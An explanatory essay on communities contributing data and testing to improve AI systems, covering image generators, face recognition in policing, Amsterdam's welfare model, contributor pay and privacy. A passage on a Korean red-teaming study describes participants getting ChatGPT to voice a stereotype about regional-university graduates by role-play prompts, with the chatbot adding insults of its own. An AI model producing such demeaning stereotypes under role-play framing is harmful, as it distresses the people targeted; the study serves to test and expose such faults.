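Automated checks missed much of what the students reported. ShieldGemma 2, a Google filter for violence, sexual content and dangerous material, passed 55.5% of the submitted pictures. That overall figure is unsurprising because the filter wasn't built to catch errors such as a misdrawn goddess. But it also passed 49% of the pictures students had marked as violent and 85% of those they had marked as sexually explicit. Either the filter missed a great deal within its own categories, or the students judged violence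 and sexual content by different standards, or both.

Some of the complaints are hard to turn into a rule. Students objected to pictures of black cats crossing a road, a monitor lizard in a house and members of Ghana's Ga people fishing on a Tuesday, which is taboo. In several of these cases, the model had drawn exactly what the student asked for. One student objected to a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque, which other people might see as a friendly scene. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond. Developers could sensibly start by separating the requests the model got wrong, such as the Diwali pictures, from the ones it fulfilled, because they can fix the wrong pictures without deciding whose taboos to enforce.

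### Can a few people speak for a group?

Members of a group disagree with each other, as the activists' agreement scores show. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, criticises earlier research for comparing insiders with outsiders as if all insiders felt the same. It hypothesises that agreement within communities is low when a post contains a slur. If that is right, a platform can't ask "the community" whether a word is acceptable and expect one answer.

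Small panels make this worse. If a group is evenly split over a post, three members chosen at random will still all agree one time in four, and the platform may take their verdict as the view of the whole group. Most tweets in the Uli dataset had only one annotator, so each of those labels is one activist's opinion.

Participants are rarely a random sample. PLACES held its workshops in English and relied on university students, who are younger and better educated than their neighbours and have probably seen more Western media. Activists, whose work focuses on abuse, may notice more of it than other members of their community or be less willing to excuse it.

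This objection matters more for labels than for red-teaming. A label used to remove posts is supposed to reflect what people in the group generally think, so the developer needs to hear from a reasonable number of people and have some idea of how they differ. A tester who finds a fault doesn't have to represent anybody. One student who knows what Saraswati holds can show that the picture is wrong. The developer can then ask a larger and more varied group how much the error matters.

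Another objection is that a rating isn't necessarily more accurate when it is higher or comes from someone the remark could hurt. People who are alert to one kind of prejudice can still hold another. Goyal and colleagues mention research on a classifier trained on labels from experts, including activists. The classifier flagged tweets in language associated with Black Americans as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in language associated with white Americans.

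Whether a rating is right also depends on the question it is meant to answer. Goyal and colleagues defined a toxic comment as one "likely to make people leave a discussion". If the developer wants to know whether Black readers will leave, Black raters have nearly first-hand knowledge, and a platform could check their predictions against what its users do. If the question is whether a post breaks a written rule, they have an advantage only if applying the rule requires knowledge that they have and others lack. If the question is whether a platform should remove the post, its author's interests count too.

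### What became of the findings

Companies sometimes run bias bounties, inviting the public to find biased behaviour in a system and scoring the submissions. Twitter held one in 2021. Some members of Queer in AI, an organisation of LGBTQ researchers, took part and were disappointed that the scoring rules overlooked common harms to queer people. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes how they asked nine teams at an academic conference in 2022 to redesign bias bounties.

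The teams raised problems that would be hard to submit to a bounty. One team discussed a clothing recommender that asks for the user's gender. Some queer people find it affirming to give theirs, but the question can also reinforce the idea that clothes are gendered. A bounty hunter could report that the recommendations are biased, but there may be no category for objecting to the question itself. Another team observed that content filters miss slurs used by small hate groups. A company that ranks problems by the number of people affected would probably fix those last.

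Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties can't work as audits unless the affected communities own them. That goes further than most of the workshop discussions, since only two of the nine teams discussed ownership, incentives and responsibilities. The participants also had the money and technical knowledge to attend an AI conference. Regardless of who took part or what they discussed, a company that writes the scoring rules can decide that a finding doesn't count, and the person who found it can't appeal. Community ownership would solve that, but the company would still control the model and could ignore the results.

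None of these studies reports that a contributor's finding led to a change in a system the public uses and that a new test then showed the fault was gone. Suvarna and colleagues came closest. They trained a classifier on affected people's judgements, improved its accuracy by almost 11 percentage points and tested it on posts not used in training. But it was a new research model, and they don't report that a platform adopted it. Tattle could put the activists' labels into its own product, Uli, which is an advantage over sending them to a company that might not use them. Arora and colleagues measured how well models learned the labels, but not whether Uli's users saw less abuse.

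Google had the best opportunity to use these findings to fix a model. Its employees led both STAR and PLACES, and the image generators that the students tested included Google's own, so those findings didn't have to be passed to another organisation. Neither paper reports a fix, though Google may have made one without publishing it. Later models may also have corrected many of the errors for unrelated reasons. The generators in PLACES include Imagen 2 and versions of Stable Diffusion that were already old when the paper came out.

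A retest would be fairly cheap. Google could run the students' roughly 20,500 descriptions through its current image generator and pay students in the same four places to judge the results. It would also need some new descriptions, because the originals are public and the generator may have been trained on them. If the generator still gave Saraswati a guitar, Google would know that the students' work had not yet fixed even the easy cases.

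## When would a better system still not help the people it harmed?

Suppose Google ran that retest and its image generator drew Saraswati with her veena every time. The students in Karnataka would benefit only if they could use the generator or if other people's use of it helped them. People affected by some other systems may not want better performance at all, because those systems harm them even when working correctly.

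### Paid once for the labels

In *Provocation*, Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) imagine a contributor named Thuy, an activist who works to preserve Vietnamese culture. A technology company pays her once to label photographs of Vietnamese artefacts so that its image generator will depict them properly. She gets no share in the data or the model. The researchers assume for the sake of argument that the model improves, then look for ways Thuy might benefit.

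If she wants to use the generator, it may be behind a paywall. The company would then be selling her community an improvement it could not have made without people like her. She may also lack a reliable internet connection or struggle with the interface.

She could benefit without using it, for example if an advertising agency generated accurate pictures of Vietnamese people for a campaign that millions saw. Dalal and colleagues doubt that this would help her much, because media scholars have found that visibility alone doesn't improve a group's material circumstances. The improvement could even harm her. A textbook publisher that used to pay Vietnamese people for advice might stop asking them, and other people could use the more accurate likenesses for impersonation or for violent and sexual images. The company could restrict such uses, but that might reduce its profits.

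The researchers acknowledge that the case is speculative. They don't conclude that communities should stay out of AI development, but they want developers to tell contributors about these barriers. The case shows how contributors could miss out on the benefits, but not how often that happens. Nobody seems to have tracked whether real contributors to an image generator later used it or lost work to it.

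The people whose recordings improved Microsoft's Azure speech service are only partly in Thuy's position. They benefit only if a business that builds on Azure makes something they use. But dictation can be useful to a person with dysarthria whether or not public attitudes change. Judging by Liang and Wassink's survey, some people would pay for it, so a company could quite easily charge contributors for the improvement their recordings made possible.

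Dalal and colleagues describe queer scholars who noticed that voice-cloning tools were worse at copying gay speakers. The scholars decided not to develop a better tool because people might use it to monitor, appropriate or mock gay voices.

### The case for staying hard to recognise

A camera used in apartheid South Africa shows how a product can work better for a group without helping it. Manufacturers had optimised colour film for light skin. Zoé Samudzi, in *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way* (The Daily Beast, 2019), describes how the government photographed Black people with Polaroid's ID-2 camera, which boosted the flash by 42% to suit darker skin. The clearer portraits went into passbooks, the documents that the state used to control where Black people could go, and made the pass system work better.

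Nabil Hassein (2017), a programmer and organiser in Brooklyn who wants to abolish police and prisons, makes a similar argument about software in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*. The essay responds to campaigns to make face recognition work as well on Black faces as on white ones. Hassein sympathises with the campaigners but expects that whoever controls the technology on a large scale will mostly be Black people's oppressors. Half of American adults were already in a police face database, and Baltimore police had used face recognition to identify people in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death.

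Hassein argues that better recognition would mainly help the state find and watch Black people. Until the technology improves, being hard to recognise may give them "some temporary advantages". Hassein suggests demanding a ban on police use of such unreliable technology, and wants communities to build their own technology for their benefit.

Samudzi disputes the most common reply, that better recognition would mean fewer wrongful arrests. Samudzi argues that American police already arrest Black people for "fitting the description", so mistaken identity is part of how the system operates and better software won't remove it. Samudzi accepts that automation can greatly help disabled and elderly people, but objects to improving tools that the state will use against Black people. Others shared the concern about inclusion, and MediaWell's *Please do not include us* (2019) lists a day-long workshop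 on the downsides of inclusion in AI and who bears them.

Both essays rest on the judgement that more effective policing is bad for Black people overall. Someone who thinks Black communities also need the police to catch burglars and rapists could accept every fact in the essays and still want the software to work. If Hassein's case for a ban rests on the technology being unreliable, it gets weaker each time a developer improves the software.

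### Missed matches and false matches

A face recognition system can miss somebody who is on the police's list, or it can match a face to the wrong person. Hassein's temporary advantage comes from missed matches, but false matches can put innocent people in jail. Software that is bad at telling Black faces apart can make both mistakes, so being hard to recognise doesn't protect someone from being mistaken for somebody else.

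CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. She spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

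British police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm used to search stored images is still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The best argument against refusing to supply data is that police are already using the technology, and a group whose members it often confuses with each other will suffer from its use whether or not they approve of it.

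More accurate software would probably have prevented some of these arrests, but so would better police work. Lipps alleges in her complaint that police treated the match alone as enough to justify an arrest (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026), McConvey blames wrongful arrests in Florida on the same practice. The British inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead.

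A rule that police must find independent evidence before an arrest would protect people of every race without anyone having to contribute a photograph. But the rule has to be enforced. A police department in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy of treating face recognition matches only as leads, but according to a lawsuit, one of its detectives relied on a match to have the wrong man arrested for cheque fraud. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). More accurate software might make such rules harder to enforce, since officers who rarely see a false match have less reason to check.

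### When the cameras recognise Black people best

Police in Essex, in the east of England, have a facial recognition system that scans passers-by and compares them with a watchlist. When University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the cameras, the system correctly identified about half of those on a watchlist, and it was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. One of the researchers told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that offenders have a greater chance of being identified if they're Black.

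One possible reason is that the developer trained the algorithm too heavily on Black faces. If so, adding the missing faces, the obvious remedy for poor recognition, helped create a new disparity. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and the National Physical Laboratory did not find a statistically significant difference when it tested the same algorithm.

Essex Police paused its deployments, asked the supplier to improve the software, and later resumed. The force maintains in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. Yet Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge test were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If race made no difference, four or more of the six would be Black only about 4% of the time. This is some evidence of a disparity, though six people are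 too few to measure it.

False matches seem rare when the police use the system. Between August 2024 and February 2025 it scanned about 1.3 million faces. Officers stopped 123 people and arrested 48, with one confirmed mistaken intervention, according to *Police tweak 'biased' facial recognition software*. After the pause, police deployed the system another 22 times and made 57 arrests, Biometric Update reports. On these figures, nearly all of the system's effects on people come from correct matches. Hassein would object to those correct matches, while the force points to arrests for robbery and serious sexual offences, and to missing people it has found.

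Accurate matching also can't correct an officer's choice of whom to scan. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone with a phone and search for the face in police databases. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those selected for scans in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population and 11% of those arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). Officers selected only 271 people in total, and the force is reviewing its approach.

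Some campaigners still want police to stop using the technology. In August 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Liberty and other groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt a planned rollout of live face recognition (Collings, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*, 2026). The British government prefers to regulate the technology. In November it announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog, and said the technology helps catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

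### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients as it tried to build a fair model for detecting incorrect welfare applications. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw describe the project in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Dutch had reason to be careful after an earlier scandal over childcare benefits, in which the national government used an algorithm to profile families and nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

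In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of those investigations find nothing wrong. The city designed a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. It gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of the applications that contained errors. It left gender, nationality and age out of the score, and chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project.

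City staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others, in the autumn of 2021 and held two more meetings. In response to the council's comments, they reduced the number of variables and excluded some that could introduce bias, including age. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

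Smart Check had learned from 3,400 past investigations, so the people in those files had supplied its training data by being investigated. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
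| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first measure and against Dutch applicants on the second. When one group has more applications that need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't score equally for both groups on every such measure. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

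To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among those whose cases had not, it did the opposite. In tests on past applications, the model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. But it had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that gap grew.

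In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the new version. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, reversing the original bias. Lighthouse Reports suggests the city had set the threshold for flagging people too low. That would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias. Some of the reversal may have been chance in a pilot of this size.

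Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to improve the model.

The pilot confirmed the council's fear of discrimination, but it couldn't settle the objection that the city shouldn't score applicants this way at all. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping the pilot left applicants with the old process. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agrees that the old process also discriminated.

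If Smart Check had worked as planned, it would have spared some people a needless investigation. But van der Vliet and other advocates most wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant paperwork and its distrust of people on welfare, and Smart Check wouldn't have addressed those problems.

### How to tell in advance

People can consider three things when a developer asks them for data: who uses the system on whom, whether its errors or its correct results cause the harm, and whether they can avoid the system. The table applies these questions to five cases.

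| System | Who uses it on whom | What does the damage | Can affected people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation for people with dysarthria | People use it on their own speech | Errors | Yes, by doing without |
| Waymo's cars near school buses | A company, on streets that children cross | Errors | No |
| Thuy's image generator | Anyone with access, to depict Vietnamese people | Errors, convincing fakes and lost work | They can avoid using it, but not being depicted |
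| Live face recognition | Police, on passers-by | False matches and, for its opponents, correct ones | Only by avoiding the cameras |
| Smart Check | A city, on welfare applicants | Wrong flags and, for its opponents, the scoring itself | Only by not claiming |

If a system harms people when its results are correct, better data will probably increase the harm. A more accurate system does help the people it failed if only its errors do damage, even if those people dislike the company. For example, parents in Austin can want Waymo's cars to stop for school buses without forgiving Waymo.

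Many systems do both kinds of damage. Contributors can then ask whether something other than their data would reduce the errors, such as a rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest. People who can't avoid the system have the most reason to agree on limits to its use before they hand over data, as Māori speakers did with their recordings. Whether a better system would help also depends on how it is used, since a model that understands a dialect could take dictation for its speakers or transcribe their tapped phone calls.

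Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. The city would still be using an algorithm on many of the same kinds of people, but a correct result could bring someone money they were owed, and a mistake might result in nothing worse than an unnecessary letter.

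## What does the work cost contributors, and who pays?

Supplying data to fix an AI system takes time, sometimes causes distress, and often means giving up some privacy, even when the people it harmed would benefit from a better system. Developers and researchers who pay contributors usually pay only for the time spent recording or testing, though much of the work happens outside that time.

### The work behind 765 dishes

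World Wide Dishes is a collection of food descriptions and photographs that volunteers built in 2024 so that researchers could test how well image generators depict dishes from around the world. It contains 765 dishes with names in 131 languages. In *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) report that they could not find 462 of these dishes in a dataset of 2,414 dishes taken from Wikipedia and its sister sites, although different spellings may explain some of the gaps. The volunteers supplied knowledge that a developer would struggle to get from the web.

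The project relied on volunteers called community ambassadors, whose work Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Human Labour of Data Work*. When social media posts brought in few dishes, ambassadors approached people individually, often friends and relatives. They ran WhatsApp groups, held office hours and translated entries. An ambassador filled in the form for people in the Democratic Republic of Congo whose mobile networks couldn't load the website. Ambassadors also noticed that contributors could translate the university's consent form but not understand it, so the organisers wrote a shorter one. Many contributors uploaded pictures they had found online, and ambassadors had to explain copyright to them. The team deleted pictures whose licence it couldn't verify, so some of this work was wasted.

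Contributors passed some of the work on to their families. Many dishes had no reliable description online, so contributors rang their mothers and grandmothers to ask about ingredients and utensils. Hall and colleagues count more than 170 ambassadors and contributors, a figure that probably leaves out most of these relatives. The work was also unevenly divided. At one point the project's public leaderboard listed 85 dishes from four people in Algeria and 33 from one person in the Philippines.

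Nobody published a count of the hours. Ten organisers, who also served as ambassadors, were involved for between seven and 12 months each, or 91 months in total. If they averaged only two hours a week, which is a guess, they would have spent about 790 hours on the project, or roughly an hour for every dish. That excludes the time of the other ambassadors and contributors. A budget that covered only the time people spent filling in forms would clearly have missed much of the work.

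Hall and colleagues wanted to pay contributors but lacked the funds. A student society at Oxford supported the work, and programmes run by OpenAI and Google helped with computing. Both companies make image generators, and the dataset is free to use, so they could benefit from the volunteers' unpaid work.

Some ambassadors were uneasy about asking friends and family to work for nothing, so they were careful about whom they approached. They had encouraged people to contribute by showing them how poorly search engines and AI systems represented their food, and they worried about exploiting the feelings this stirred up. These accounts come from nine organisers reflecting on their own project. We know what contributors thought only through these organisers, and someone who felt used might not have told the friend who recruited them.

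### What other projects pay

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) paid each participant $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. That is at least twice South Korea's 2025 minimum wage. By contrast, TIME reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

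Hourly pay is a poor guide to how well a project treats people. In 2019, Google's contractors offered a $5 gift card for a face scan. If a scan took ten minutes, that was $30 an hour, the highest rate of the three projects. Yet this was the project that reportedly misled the people it recruited.

Paying contributors by the hour also leaves out the people who recruit and help them. Hall and colleagues recommend giving ambassadors formal roles in future projects and funding licence checks. Organisations bear similar costs, as when a school district lends Waymo its staff for four hours or a civil society group flags posts for a platform.

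### Epistemic exploitation

In *Epistemic Exploitation*, Berenstain (2016) uses the title term for cases where privileged people compel marginalised people to explain their oppression to them. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) The work is typically unpaid and emotionally tiring, and often nobody recognises it as work. It also takes time the person explaining could have spent on something else. Berenstain argues that this loss remains even if the listener learns from the explanation and becomes an ally.

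The compulsion can be subtle. In one of Berenstain's examples, a white woman touches the hair of a Black woman named Amina without asking. Amina objects, and a white acquaintance asks why she was so rude. Amina is tired and doesn't want to explain, but if she refuses, he may see her as an angry Black woman, so either choice hurts her. Berenstain calls this a double bind and distinguishes it from cases where a marginalised person freely chooses to explain.

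World Wide Dishes meets part of this description. Contributors were unpaid and drew on their experience of being overlooked. But people could ignore the invitation and were unlikely to be punished for doing so. The pressure came from the prospect that AI systems would otherwise keep misrepresenting their food. Hall and colleagues warn against presenting the choice as "participate or be excluded", because the phrase hides why some cultures are missing from the data.

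Whether that pressure amounts to compulsion depends partly on who could remove it. A student project with no money can't fix a company's image generator, so it isn't withholding the repair. A large developer could hire people from the affected group. If it instead tells them that the repair depends on volunteers, it creates the pressure itself, and Berenstain's criticism applies much more strongly.

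Dunne and Kotsonis (2022), in *Epistemic exploitation in education*, offer a test that is easier to apply. They argue that asking marginalised people about their experience becomes exploitative when the person asking assumes, without question, that marginalised people have a duty to educate others. In their example, a professor invites an academic who has had mental health problems to give a talk about them. She declines because she is too busy, but reluctantly agrees when he presses her, saying she owes it to fellow sufferers. Some of her audience are unreceptive. Dunne and Kotsonis compare this to gambling with someone else's money, since the professor loses nothing if the talk goes badly.

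A developer can apply the same test to its own requests by checking whether, when a contributor says no, it accepts the answer and looks elsewhere or tells the contributor that their community will suffer.

### Should contributors always be paid?

One objection is that many contributors, like most of those at Tattle, care more about the purpose of the work than the fee, and calling them exploited can dismiss their judgement about how to spend their time. One World Wide Dishes ambassador, who had organised free AI classes in Lagos for over six years, saw the project as a way for Africans to help build technology that works for them.

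Payment can also pressure someone who badly needs $38 into accepting a distressing task they would otherwise refuse, a problem research ethicists call undue inducement. Hall and colleagues chose not to use professional data workers partly because those workers rely on contributing data for their income.

These are reasons to be careful about how to pay contributors, but weak reasons not to pay them. Withholding the money does nothing for a poor person, and unpaid work favours people who don't need to earn money that evening. Nurses who find their work meaningful still expect wages, and contributors who don't want the money can turn it down. A developer can reduce the pressure by paying in full even if the contributor stops early, as Kim and colleagues did. One of their participants asked to stop ten minutes before the end.

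### Forty-five minutes of testing for stereotypes

Kim and colleagues' small study measures how people feel before and after trying to make a chatbot insult them, which most red-teaming projects don't measure. The 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Koreans have a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*, and a stereotype that people who attended them are less able. Employers may screen out their graduates, and families may object to them as marriage partners.

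Each participant joined by video call. After a 20-minute introduction to AI bias and red-teaming, they spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express the stereotype. They could adapt ready-made strategies, such as telling the chatbot to play a prejudiced character. One participant, who had worked as a tutor, asked ChatGPT to play a parent gossiping about a tutor from a regional university. Its reply included details he hadn't supplied, such as that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence.

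Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 unclear. They answered questionnaires immediately before and after the 45 minutes. The table gives the size of each change as Cohen's d. (The last two values are calculated from the study's test statistics.)

| Measure | Change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
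| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | Not significant | 0.27 |
| Positive emotions | Not significant | 0.08 |

Collective self-esteem concerns how people regard their group, and how they think others regard it. In a before-and-after study like this one, Cohen's d is

$$d = \frac{\text{average change}}{\text{standard deviation of the changes}}$$

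The standard deviation measures how much the changes varied from person to person. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the changes followed a bell curve, a d of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of people were more distressed after the task than before. With only 20 participants, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6.

Cohen's d doesn't measure how distressed anyone was. Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100. A d of 1.08 could come from an average rise of 30 points with a standard deviation of 28, or from a rise of 5 points with a standard deviation of 4.6. A large d therefore means that the rise was consistent, but it may or may not have been severe.

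Interviews give a better idea of severity. Five of the 20 interviewees had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support, including a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Several took the chatbot's insults as evidence of what people privately think. One said, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from so many people's writing.

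Failing to break the chatbot could also hurt participants. One failed at every attempt and felt ashamed of having tried to make ChatGPT agree that they were inferior. Another found its refusals reassuring.

The result for collective self-esteem is weaker than the result for distress. Its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. Kim and colleagues ran at least ten such tests and report no adjustment for this, so the result could easily be due to chance. The finding that individual self-esteem was unchanged is also uncertain, because it fell slightly and a study of 20 people is too small to distinguish a small fall from no change.

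### Was it worth it to them?

Most participants spoke well of the experience, and fourteen said 45 minutes was too short. Participants described pride in breaking the system, relief at discussing a subject that Koreans tend to avoid, and a new wariness about what chatbots tell them. Kim and colleagues interpret these reactions as a sense of agency, meaning that people felt able to act on the problem instead of just enduring it.

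The researchers used a questionnaire to measure distress but not agency. The evidence on agency comes from interviews held the same day by the team that had designed the task and explained its value. Participants may have been polite, or may have wanted the discomfort to have been worthwhile. One said that such wounds "have to accumulate" for AI to become more ethical. That hope depends on a developer using the results, and Kim and colleagues don't report that any did.

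The researchers also gave participants more protection than a company is likely to provide by default. They warned applicants about offensive content and turned away seven who showed signs of being at risk of renewed trauma. They asked participants to reconfirm their consent on the day. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and could stop the session. Afterwards, participants took a break with a five-minute breathing meditation, were interviewed and debriefed, and received contact details for free counselling. No participant reported distress serious enough to need a direct referral.

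It's unclear how much these precautions helped, because everyone received the same ones. Participants filled in the second questionnaire before the meditation, and the researchers didn't measure distress again. The distress may have faded within the hour or lasted for weeks.

The study also had no comparison group. Some of the distress may have come from doing a hard task under a time limit, since participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and some from reading abuse of any kind. To find out how much came from reading abuse about themselves, researchers would need to give the same task to graduates of prestigious universities, and a task about an unrelated stereotype to people like these participants. The selection process could have raised or lowered the reported distress. Applicants had to describe past discomfort over the stereotype, which may have made the sample unusually sensitive,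 but the researchers also excluded the people most at risk.

A developer might try to avoid the harm by having people outside the targeted group write the prompts. In the STAR experiment, outsiders made the chatbot fail about as often as members of the group did, and identity mattered mainly when people judged the results. Members could instead judge a selection of answers, without having to invent insults about themselves. Some of the Korean participants thought outsiders would ask shallower questions, but no outsiders took part, so this wasn't tested. Kim and colleagues suggest a simpler change. They would count a chatbot's good answers as achievements too, so that participants could also succeed without getting the chatbot to insult them.

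A single session is little evidence of how this work affects people who do it as a job. Kim and colleagues cite research on content moderators who review child sexual abuse material, some of whom develop symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder. Stereotypes about universities are much milder, but red-teamers have to think up abusive content as well as read it.

### Face scans for Google's Pixel 4

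Loss of privacy is harder to measure, because the harm may come years later or never. In 2019 Google was preparing the Pixel 4, a phone with face unlock. Face recognition had often worked worse on darker skin, and Google wanted data from a wider range of faces. Contractors working through the staffing company Randstad approached people in several American cities and offered them $5 gift cards for their face data.

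That October, several people who had worked on the project told the New York Daily News that supervisors had told them to seek out people with darker skin. In Atlanta this reportedly included homeless Black people. Some said they were told to hurry people through the consent form, or to hide that the phone was recording their faces. One said the team chose homeless people because they were less likely to talk to the press. Google suspended the collection and said it was investigating, but defended the aim of making the feature work for people of all skin tones.

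Google's aim was reasonable, since more data can fix a dataset that is missing some faces. But someone who thinks they are playing with a new phone hasn't agreed to give Google a scan of their face. The gift card makes this worse, because $5 matters most to a person with no money. A homeless person in 2019 was also unlikely to buy the phone that their scan improved. If the scan leaks, they can't change their face as they could a password.

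### YouTube asks for a face to find deepfakes

YouTube openly asks people for footage of their faces and, in return, offers protection from deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered videos of real people. To enrol in its likeness detection tool, a person must manage a YouTube channel, be over 18, and submit a government identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube uses that video and images from the person's own uploads to make a template, a mathematical description of the face. It checks each new upload once against the templates. The person then reviews the matches and can ask YouTube to remove them.

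YouTube's deepfake tracking tool can be useful. Mikhail Varshavski, a doctor with more than 14 million subscribers, found a fake version of himself selling a "miracle" supplement on TikTok. He now uses the tool to review dozens of manipulated videos a week, according to CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025), so protecting his likeness still takes up his time. Since August 2026, enrolled people have also been able to make claims that can block a video completely, according to Rijo's *Likeness detection* (2026).

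CNBC raised the question of what else Google might do with the face data. The sign-up form referred to Google's general privacy policy, which allows the company to train AI models on public content, including biometric information. Two critics, Dan Neely and Luke Arrigoni, said they wouldn't recommend the tool to their clients. Both run companies that sell likeness protection, which gave them a commercial reason to be wary of a free competitor, but the wording they objected to was real. YouTube said Google had never trained AI models on creators' biometric data. It promised to consider clearer language but said its underlying policy wouldn't change.

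The terms are now more specific. Rijo reports that enrolling doesn't by itself allow Google to train models on the data. A separate, optional checkbox lets YouTube use face and voice templates to improve likeness detection, and people can withdraw that permission. YouTube's help page says Google won't use the enrolment data to train its generative AI models without the person's consent. If Google follows these terms, they answer much of the criticism, but an outsider can't easily check whether it does.

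Three details still matter to somebody deciding whether to enrol.

- YouTube keeps the video, legal name and template for up to three years from the person's last sign-in. Each sign-in restarts the clock, so for a regular user the data stay until they turn the tool off or delete their account.

- Turning the tool off deletes those records, but information from the identity document is also stored in the person's payments profile, and they have to delete it there separately.

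- The help page explains how to withdraw permission for improving the detection models. It doesn't explain what happens to a model that YouTube has already improved with the person's template.

The system also scans people who never enrolled, because to find one creator's face it has to detect every face in a new video, including children's. YouTube says that it discards those scans immediately and can't use them to identify anyone who hasn't signed up. Macdonald (2026) reports in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that YouTube added voice matching in September 2026 to improve accuracy. The tool therefore now handles a second kind of biometric data.

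The exchange is uncomfortable because Google also sells tools that can make deepfakes. CNBC reported that Google trained its video generator, Veo 3, on a selection of YouTube videos, which could include hundreds of hours of footage of Varshavski. Creators like him may have supplied training data for such a tool without being asked, and they now have to supply more data to get help finding fakes of themselves. If they refuse, they can still report a fake through YouTube's ordinary privacy complaints, but they have to find the video themselves.

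### How StopNCII avoids collecting the image

StopNCII helps adults whose intimate pictures someone has shared, or threatens to share, without their consent. SWGfL, a British charity, launched it in 2021 with support from Meta. StopNCII doesn't ask victims to send the pictures to anyone, which they might reasonably be afraid to do.

The victim selects the picture on their own phone or computer, and software on the device calculates a hash, a string of characters that depends on the picture's contents. The picture stays on the device. Only the hash goes to StopNCII, which shares it with participating platforms. They compare it with hashes of pictures on their own services. If a platform finds a match, it checks the picture against its rules and can remove it.

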